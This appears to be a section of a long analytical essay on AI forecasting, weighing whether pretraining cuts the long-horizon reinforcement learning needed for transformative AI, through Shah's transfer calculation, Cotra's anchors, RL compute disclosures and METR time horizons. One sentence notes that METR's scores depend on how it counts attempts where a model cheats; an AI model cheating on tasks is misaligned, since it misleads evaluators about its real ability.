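Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much Python training data can be replaced by pretraining on English text. They trained some networks on Python alone and others on text first and then on Python, a second stage called fine-tuning. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a network of the same size trained from scratch would need to predict code as well as the fine-tuned network. For a network with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

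When fine-tuning data was scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the number of characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. Making the network ten times larger helped about as much as collecting 100 times more Python code.

The formula did not hold when Python was plentiful, and pretraining could even hurt performance. Small pretrained networks never caught up with those trained from scratch, even on 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues tested only prediction, and they say it isn't clear how far the findings would apply to reinforcement learning.

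### Shah's estimate

Shah used the formula to estimate how much pretraining would reduce the computation needed to train a network on a task with a very long horizon. He imagined a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that needs 10¹³ data points. Let M be the computation needed to train it if every data point is short. Training would then take 10⁷ × M if every data point were 10⁷ times longer. If the short data points lasted one second, the long ones would last about 116 days.

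His idea was to pretrain a larger network on short data, so that it would need fewer long examples. The calculation has five steps:

1. Make the network c times larger. In Cotra's framework it then needs c^0.8 times as much pretraining data, so pretraining costs c^1.8 × M.
2. Require transfer to supply almost all of the 10¹³ data points, so that 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × (3 × 10¹⁴ × c)^0.38 = 10¹³.
3. Solve for the long examples still needed, which gives D_F = 7.74 × 10¹⁷ × c^−2.1.
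4. Price each long example at 10⁷M / 10¹³, or a millionth of M.
5. Add the two costs and find the value of c that makes the total smallest:

total cost / M = c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−2.1

The total is lowest at c ≈ 1,163, where it is about 6 × 10⁵, a 16-fold reduction from 10⁷. Shah had expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude, so his forecast hardly changed.

Even at face value, this result counts against the argument's fourth premise, because it leaves far more than a little reinforcement learning. About 2.8 × 10¹¹ long examples remain, only 35 times fewer than before. At 116 days each, they add up to about 90 billion years of experience, and they account for 46% of the computation.

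The fourth step also leaves something out. A network c times larger costs c times more to run on every example. Shah counts this for pretraining but not for the long examples. With the missing factor, the total becomes

c^1.8 + 7.74 × 10¹¹ × c^−1.1

Its minimum is about 4.6 × 10⁷, at c ≈ 10,600, which is more than four times the computation needed to train from scratch. So under Shah's assumptions, enlarging the network doesn't save computation.

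A larger network may also need fewer examples to reach the same performance, which would again reduce the computation needed. Shah's fixed target of 10¹³ doesn't account for this. The effect may be modest, though. For the video game StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest one after about half as much play.

### Why the figure is so fragile

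Shah called his calculation "super bogus". He saw no reason why the constants for English and Python should apply to transformative AI, and he doubted that the formula would hold for such large networks. The enlarged network would have 3.5 × 10¹⁷ parameters, roughly 200 million times as many as the largest that Hernandez and colleagues trained.

Small errors in the constants matter enormously here. Solving for D_F means raising everything else to the power 1/0.18, or about 5.6, so doubling the constant 19,000 would cut the number of long examples by a factor of 47. The table shows what happens to the saving when one part of the formula changes:

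| Change to the transfer formula | Saving as Shah calculated it | Saving with the missing factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | None |
| Exponent on network size 0.36 instead of 0.38 | 2 times | None |
| Exponent on network size 0.40 | 130 times | 4 times |
| Data counted in tokens of four characters | None | None |
| Constants for pretraining on half text, half other code | 33 times | 2.5 times |

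The fourth row changes only the unit, from characters of Python, which Shah treated as data points, to tokens, which are a language model's actual data points. The last row uses constants that Hernandez and colleagues measured after adding other programming languages to the pretraining data. With the missing factor included, this row gives about 420 million long examples, far fewer than the 2.8 × 10¹¹ in Shah's version. If the comparison carries over at all, it suggests that a developer gains a lot by pretraining on data that resembles the final task, such as records of people doing long projects.

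Later work on language models, known as the Chinchilla result, also changed the exponent in the first step by finding that data should grow in direct proportion to network size. Replacing c^1.8 with c² in Shah's version halves the saving, to a factor of about 8.

The formula also places no limit on the benefit of a larger pretrained network. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula, with a "transfer gap" that limits how much pretraining can help even with infinite pretraining data. That formula has no term for network size, so it can't simply replace the one in Shah's calculation. But if long projects have such a gap, more pretraining will at some point stop reducing the number of long examples needed.

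### Cotra's GPT-N anchor

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) was more optimistic than Cotra's 2020 report, which had assumed a median of 32 subjective seconds even for the short range of horizons. She now gave significant weight to a possibility she called "GPT-N", in which training transformative AI would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. She thought developers would probably still use reinforcement learning afterwards, but that it would need many orders of magnitude less data than the original training.

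A one-second horizon cuts computation by a factor of about 30,000 compared with the 8.8-hour median of her medium range. This saving depends on full episodes being "many orders of magnitude" fewer than other data points, because in the earlier calculation for the online shop project, they used most of the computation even when they made up only one in a hundred data points.

Her main reason for expecting long horizons in 2020 had been that a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. To train that ability directly, a developer would have the model learn something hard from scratch, such as a new kind of mathematics, and then use it, all within one episode, so each data point would last about as long as a person takes to learn the skill. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

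By 2022 she still hadn't seen much evidence that anyone could train this ability with little computation. Language models could pick up a translation task from two examples, but a bilingual person would understand that task immediately, so this was weak evidence about learning skills that take people a long time. She was also unimpressed by EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It spent much of that time learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been more convinced by a model that trained on many games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

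She changed her view of what the model had to do. If automating AI research was enough for a transformative impact, the first transformative models could work on programming tasks close to their training data. They wouldn't need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, because their successors could acquire that ability. Much of the reduction in her estimate therefore comes from choosing an easier target, and isn't evidence that pretraining makes the harder one achievable with little computation.

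*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, argues that a pretrained model still needs a great deal of data for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This is compatible with GPT-N as long as the work stays close to the pretraining data. One reader of Cotra's update doubted that it would stay that close, because companies keep much of the specialised code for large-scale training private.

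### Whether horizon belongs to a task or a training run

The GPT-N anchor treats horizon length as a property of the whole training run. Shah had already argued about this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who read Cotra's definition as the average length of a data point during training. GPT-3 had a tiny horizon by that reading, but it had still learned a surprising range of skills. A future model could practise making plans and carrying them out over several days, and its average horizon would stay short as long as most of its training was prediction.

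Shah replied that horizon length describes a task, so it makes no sense to ask what GPT-3's horizon length is. People will presumably build a good summariser before a good personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretrained model. He argued that in Cotra's framework, only horizon length could explain why the summariser would come first. If a forecaster gives both systems a horizon of one second because both were mostly pretrained, the forecaster would predict that they arrive at the same time, unless the forecast includes another measure of difficulty.

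Shah conceded that Kokotajlo's reading matched the wording of the report, which assumed that developers would train a model for only one task. The two readings give the same number under that assumption. He also accepted that a developer might do most of the learning through prediction and then fine-tune on the long task using negligible computation. He said this was an important reason he gave short horizons as much weight as he did.

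Kokotajlo's average is the right quantity for calculating, after training, how much computation was used. It is much less useful for predicting that amount, because calculating the average requires knowing how many long episodes the model will need. A forecaster who assumes a one-second average has already assumed the fourth premise, that the model will need few long episodes.

When Shah put all his weight on short horizons, his median date for transformative AI moved about 10 years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo did the same and got a median of 2031, although both had also changed other settings.

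Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, argues that horizons made little difference compared with the pace of progress. Cotra's report and a later update by Tom Davidson had implied that effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6 times a year. More recent data suggests 10.7 times, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. The faster the growth, the less time any given saving is worth:

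| Saving | Years gained at 3.6 times a year | Years gained at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (Shah's estimate) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 30,000 times (from 8.8 hours to one second) | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| 10⁷ times (Shah's entire horizon penalty) | 12.6 | 6.8 |

Four years is still a big difference to anyone preparing for the technology. Astral Codex Ten also rules out Cotra's shortest horizons because, by METR's measurements, models can already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses METR's time horizons with Cotra's effective horizon length.

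### Whether the cost rises in proportion to the horizon

Shah's penalty of 10⁷ assumes that a horizon 10⁷ times longer requires 10⁷ times more computation. In the handwritten-digits experiment, Hilton and colleagues instead found a fixed part, a, plus a part that grows with the horizon h:

samples = a + b × h

If a is 1,000 times as large as b, extending the horizon from 1 to 10⁷ multiplies the number of samples needed by only about 10,000. Training from scratch would then take a thousandth of the computation Shah assumed, so pretraining would save less. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part, a, is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

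They also found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times more training on the strategy game Dota 2 than on a digit task with a horizon of one. Dota 2's longer horizon is a plausible cause, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

When rewards are rare, however, the computation needed can grow much faster than the horizon, as in the chain of forks, so Shah's penalty could also be far too small.

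Hilton and colleagues also compared their networks with people, which roughly indicates how much prior knowledge might help. They guessed that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match an infinitely large network after 5 billion steps, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. In StarPilot, people were about 10,000 times more efficient, largely because they already know how to recognise objects. Hilton and colleagues expected pretraining to narrow these gaps. A saving of that size would far exceed Shah's factor of 16, but these estimates are for video games that take minutes to an hour.

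### A budget for long episodes

A simpler approach is to ask how many long episodes a developer could afford. Suppose pretraining uses 10¹³ tokens, and reinforcement learning then uses E episodes of L tokens each. If every token costs the same, reinforcement learning stays below a tenth of the total as long as

E × L < 10¹³ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

Tokens in reinforcement learning cost somewhat more, because the model has to generate them before it can learn from them. By the counting rules that Hilton and colleagues use, running a network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter and working out the update costs another 4. Pretraining therefore costs 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and reinforcement learning costs 8. This lowers the limit on E × L to about 8.3 × 10¹¹:

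| Tokens per episode, L | Example | Most episodes, E |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A hard competition problem | 83 million |
| 100,000 | A longer problem | 8.3 million |
| 1 million | A task that takes a person 90 minutes, by Ord's guess | 830,000 |
| 27 million | A 40-hour project at the same rate | 31,000 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes would fit the budget at 100,000 tokens each. At 27 million tokens each, they would cost 19 times as much as the pretraining. (*How much reinforcement learning frontier models still receive* covers what developers actually spend.)

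The table counts only the model's own computation. An agent working on the online shop also has to run the shop's software and its tests. If that takes as much computation as running and training the model, the developer can run only half as many episodes with the same total computation.

Whether 31,000 week-long episodes are enough depends on how good the model is at the start. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 310 of the episodes will be successes. If it succeeds once in 100,000, there is a 73% chance that none will be. If the developer spreads the episodes over 1,000 kinds of project, each kind gets 31 attempts.

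A developer can run more episodes on the same budget by including shorter tasks. Someone who spends half the budget on episodes of 100,000 tokens can run about 4 million of them and have enough left for 15,000 week-long episodes. This works only if skills learned on the shorter tasks carry over to the longer ones, and a developer can't use the formula for English and Python to predict how well they will.

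## How much reinforcement learning frontier models still receive

For the model it released in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 0.2% as much computing time after pretraining as during it. A year later it reported more than 10%. This growth counts against a simple reading of the argument's fourth premise, that a pretrained model needs little reinforcement learning. But models have begun to do software work that would take a person months, and developers probably don't train them on episodes anywhere near that long. Developers seem to be avoiding most of the computing time that long episodes would require, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to pretraining.

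### What developers have disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining and 5,000 of post-training, which covers all the stages after the base model. The second figure is a little misleading because it can't include the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of V3's pretraining total.

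Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a much higher outside estimate for R1, of 2 trillion tokens and about 20% of the cost of pretraining. This looks too high. Spread over R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, 2 trillion tokens would be about 380,000 each, whereas R1 uses 12,000 to 23,000 on a competition problem. Even at 23,000 tokens each, the episodes come to 122 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining. The share in GPU-hours is larger partly because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. (R1 and R1-Zero had separate training runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.)

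OpenAI has given only a ratio between two models. It says o3 received ten times as much computation for reasoning training as o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. If o1's reasoning training used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining, o3's would have used about 38%. If o1's used 20%, o3's would have used twice as much as pretraining.

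xAI says that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That could mean as much computation as pretraining, or only as large a cluster. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's statement that it used ten times as much computation for this stage as it had for Grok 3. An xAI co-founder also claimed ten times as much as any rival model, according to R&D World, but rivals don't publish the numbers needed to check this.

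The latest of these figures comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

| Model | Reported amount | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% of pretraining | All post-training, in GPU-hours | Company figures |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of pretraining | Reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours | Calculated by Khatri and colleagues from company figures |
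| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 20% of pretraining | Reinforcement learning, by cost | Outside estimate from Epoch AI |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Reasoning training | Company claim, no absolute figure |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "Pretraining scale"; 10 times Grok 3 | Reinforcement learning | Company claims, no absolute figure |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | More than 10% of pretraining | All post-training | Company claim |

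A growing budget for reinforcement learning doesn't prove that models need this much of it. A developer will keep adding more as long as the next GPU-hour helps more than another GPU-hour of pretraining, even if the first few hours supplied most of the benefit. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives some evidence that the early hours did supply most of it. It finds that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on mathematics and science tests without using much more training computation.

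DeepSeek's methods also depend on a capable starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the pretraining data contained a lot of recorded reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated practice tasks such as planning a trip within a budget, then kept the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning also used 24,667 tasks made from public records of programmers fixing bugs. The model had to fix each bug itself and pass the tests.

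*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to get more out of trial and error. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A single model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by on-policy distillation, which replaces the final stage of reinforcement learning used for V3.2. Training the specialists still requires trial and error, but the final model can learn what worked from token-by-token feedback.

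### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised mathematics problems, and they tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

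Here C is the computation used, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. The model has made half of the possible gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, after which more training of the same kind can add very little.

The researchers fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Their best method, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61%. Other methods had lower ceilings, sometimes because of small technical details. In one case, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling, which is mildly encouraging for training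 on longer episodes.

A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. This fits the fourth premise well, since the better starting model needed less reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in size, design and pretraining, and any of these could have helped.

It is unclear whether long projects have similar curves. Khatri and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn tasks to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most budgets allow. Before that, each doubling of computation produces roughly the same gain. That simpler rule predicted results reliably up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning, where training is noisier.

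### Episodes and the tasks that models complete

Episodes in published studies are short. Most of those in the ScaleRL study were limited to 16,384 tokens, including the problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) limits its travel-planning agents to 30,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. Commercial episodes may be much longer. DeepSeek built V4's training software to handle sequences of a million tokens, although typical episodes may be shorter. At 50 tokens a second, a model would need about five and a half hours to write a million tokens, plus the time its tools take to run.

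Ord's guess of a million tokens for 90 minutes of human work gives a rough way to compare episodes with tasks:

| | Tokens | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit in the ScaleRL study | 16,384 | 1.5 minutes |
| Limit for the travel-planning agents | 30,000 | 3 minutes |
| Longest sequence V4's training software is built for | 1 million | 90 minutes |
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 million | 4 hours 49 minutes |
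| Three months of full-time work | 330 million | 500 hours |

The rate is meant for work with tools and is too low for hard mathematics, where a person might spend half an hour on a problem that takes a model 16,000 tokens.

METR's figure for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 is the horizon for a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model usually finishes such tasks much sooner than a person would. METR's original set had only about 170 tasks, few of them longer than two hours, and most of the long ones had only an estimated human time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The result also depends on how METR scores attempts in which a model cheats,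 because counting them as successes lengthens the horizon.

Success on tasks much longer than any training episode would be good evidence that developers can avoid long episodes, but METR's results don't establish such success. Opus 4.5's horizon is longer than a million-token episode at Ord's rate, but Anthropic's episodes could be longer than that, since an agent can summarise its work and continue in a fresh context window. METR also points out that any task a computer can grade could serve as a training environment, so its tests may resemble what models were trained on. On tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

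The best candidate is a set of experiments that Ryan Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He gave AI agents two software projects that would each take people roughly 3 to 30 years. By his estimate, the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was low quality. He spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He doesn't identify the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates.

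Greenblatt thinks it generally won't be practical to train agents on episodes that use as many resources as they do in deployment. If so, these agents worked on projects far longer than anything they had practised. They may have learned how to do this from human records, but they may instead have learned to plan and recover from mistakes in shorter episodes of reinforcement learning, then applied those skills for longer. The developer avoids running long training episodes either way, but the argument's explanation is correct only if the skills came from pretraining on human records.

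### Whether the long tasks were really long

A third possibility is that the agents never had to manage a months-long task as a whole. Greenblatt had chosen projects that could be checked easily and with few resources. An agent could write tests, run them, fix the faults and repeat, and the next round of tests usually revealed any bad decisions. If long tasks can be split into short ones like this, a model can learn each piece from quick feedback, and Cotra's horizon penalty hardly applies.

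People also break long projects into parts. AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook one stage at a time, from programming the site to raising money and hiring staff, and regrouped when plans failed. The group infers that going from a horizon of one year to 100,000 years may require fewer new skills than going from a second to a day. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt disagreed about how long projects must be before longer ones require few new skills. He thought the skills for a project of a few months would also be enough for one of several years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work would not be enough for several months.

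Splitting up a task shortens the wait for feedback only if someone can judge each piece when it is finished. An agent's own tests on Tuesday could easily have missed the engineer's double charge. Greenblatt finds that agents do worse on software whose parts interact in complicated ways, and much worse when progress depends on good ideas. On a task to improve an already well-optimised piece of AI research, the agent made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mostly by tinkering.

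He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts the ratio at about 20 and thinks it could be well over 100. In his experience, agents do best when they can check their own work as they go, noticeably worse when only the developer can check it during training, and only a little worse again when nobody can check it easily. If reinforcement learning were the main reason for success on long tasks, performance should drop most when developers can no longer grade the work. He instead sees the biggest drop when agents can no longer check their own work. This ranking is one experienced user's impression, but it favours the view that agents succeed on long projects by working in short, tested steps.

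### Why task lengths have grown faster since 2024

METR's original paper estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. METR reports that they grew about sixfold in the nine months after that paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. Several explanations fit the timing of this speedup.

METR's original time-horizon paper, which AI Futures Project quotes, suggests that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to reward models for the final outcomes of tasks with many actions. It adds that post-training may use computation more efficiently than pretraining to increase the length of tasks models can complete. This is nearly the opposite of the argument that pretraining on human data can substitute for long-horizon reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that the gain might happen only once, as developers use up the easy improvements.

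Returns from reinforcement learning continued, though for a while a one-off gain looked likely. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, and the data were consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by a return to nearly the old rate. But later models beat his expectations, and his 2026 post puts the doubling time for 2025 as a whole at about three and a half months. He attributes part of the further progress he expected to pretraining.

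Ord's estimates in *How well does RL scale* are less favourable to reinforcement learning. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining computation, which he equates to roughly 1,000 times more computation at answering time. He estimates that matching this with reinforcement learning alone would take the square of 1,000, or a million times more reinforcement learning computation. A company that already uses as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining couldn't come close to that increase. These figures rest on little data, but if they are even roughly right, continued large gains from reinforcement learning will require better pretrained models.

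Larger pretraining runs are a weaker explanation for progress in 2025 than in 2026. Greenblatt believed GPT-5's pretrained model was probably not much better than those of its predecessors, so most of GPT-5's improvement would have come from other causes. For 2026, he expected a large increase in training computation, mostly for pretraining. He also thinks an agent's judgement comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and improves more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. The biologist needed this judgement when she decided to give up on her first gene. If he is right, better pretraining matters most for long tasks that nobody can test automatically.

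Better scaffolding, the software that organises an agent's sessions and notes, has also helped. Greenblatt considers it important once a task takes up more than about a third of the text a model can handle at once, and basic versions were not enough for his largest projects. But he thinks it would make only a moderate difference on METR's tasks, where the models are limited by their ability. Better scaffolding therefore explains the months-long software projects better than it explains the trend in METR's measurements.

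Nobody can yet tell how much each of these changes contributed, because developers made them all at about the same time and published few details. The table of budgets can't settle the question either, since the amount of reinforcement learning a model received doesn't show how much it helped. No public experiment has varied pretraining and reinforcement learning independently at the scale of the leading models. Such an experiment would start with several models that differ only in how much human data they had learned from, train each with the same range of amounts of reinforcement learning on short episodes, and test them all on projects lasting weeks. If the models with more pretraining needed much less reinforcement learning to finish those projects, that would directly support the fourth premise. The comparison between Scout and the smaller model comes closest, but it used mathematics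 problems that fit into a single answer.
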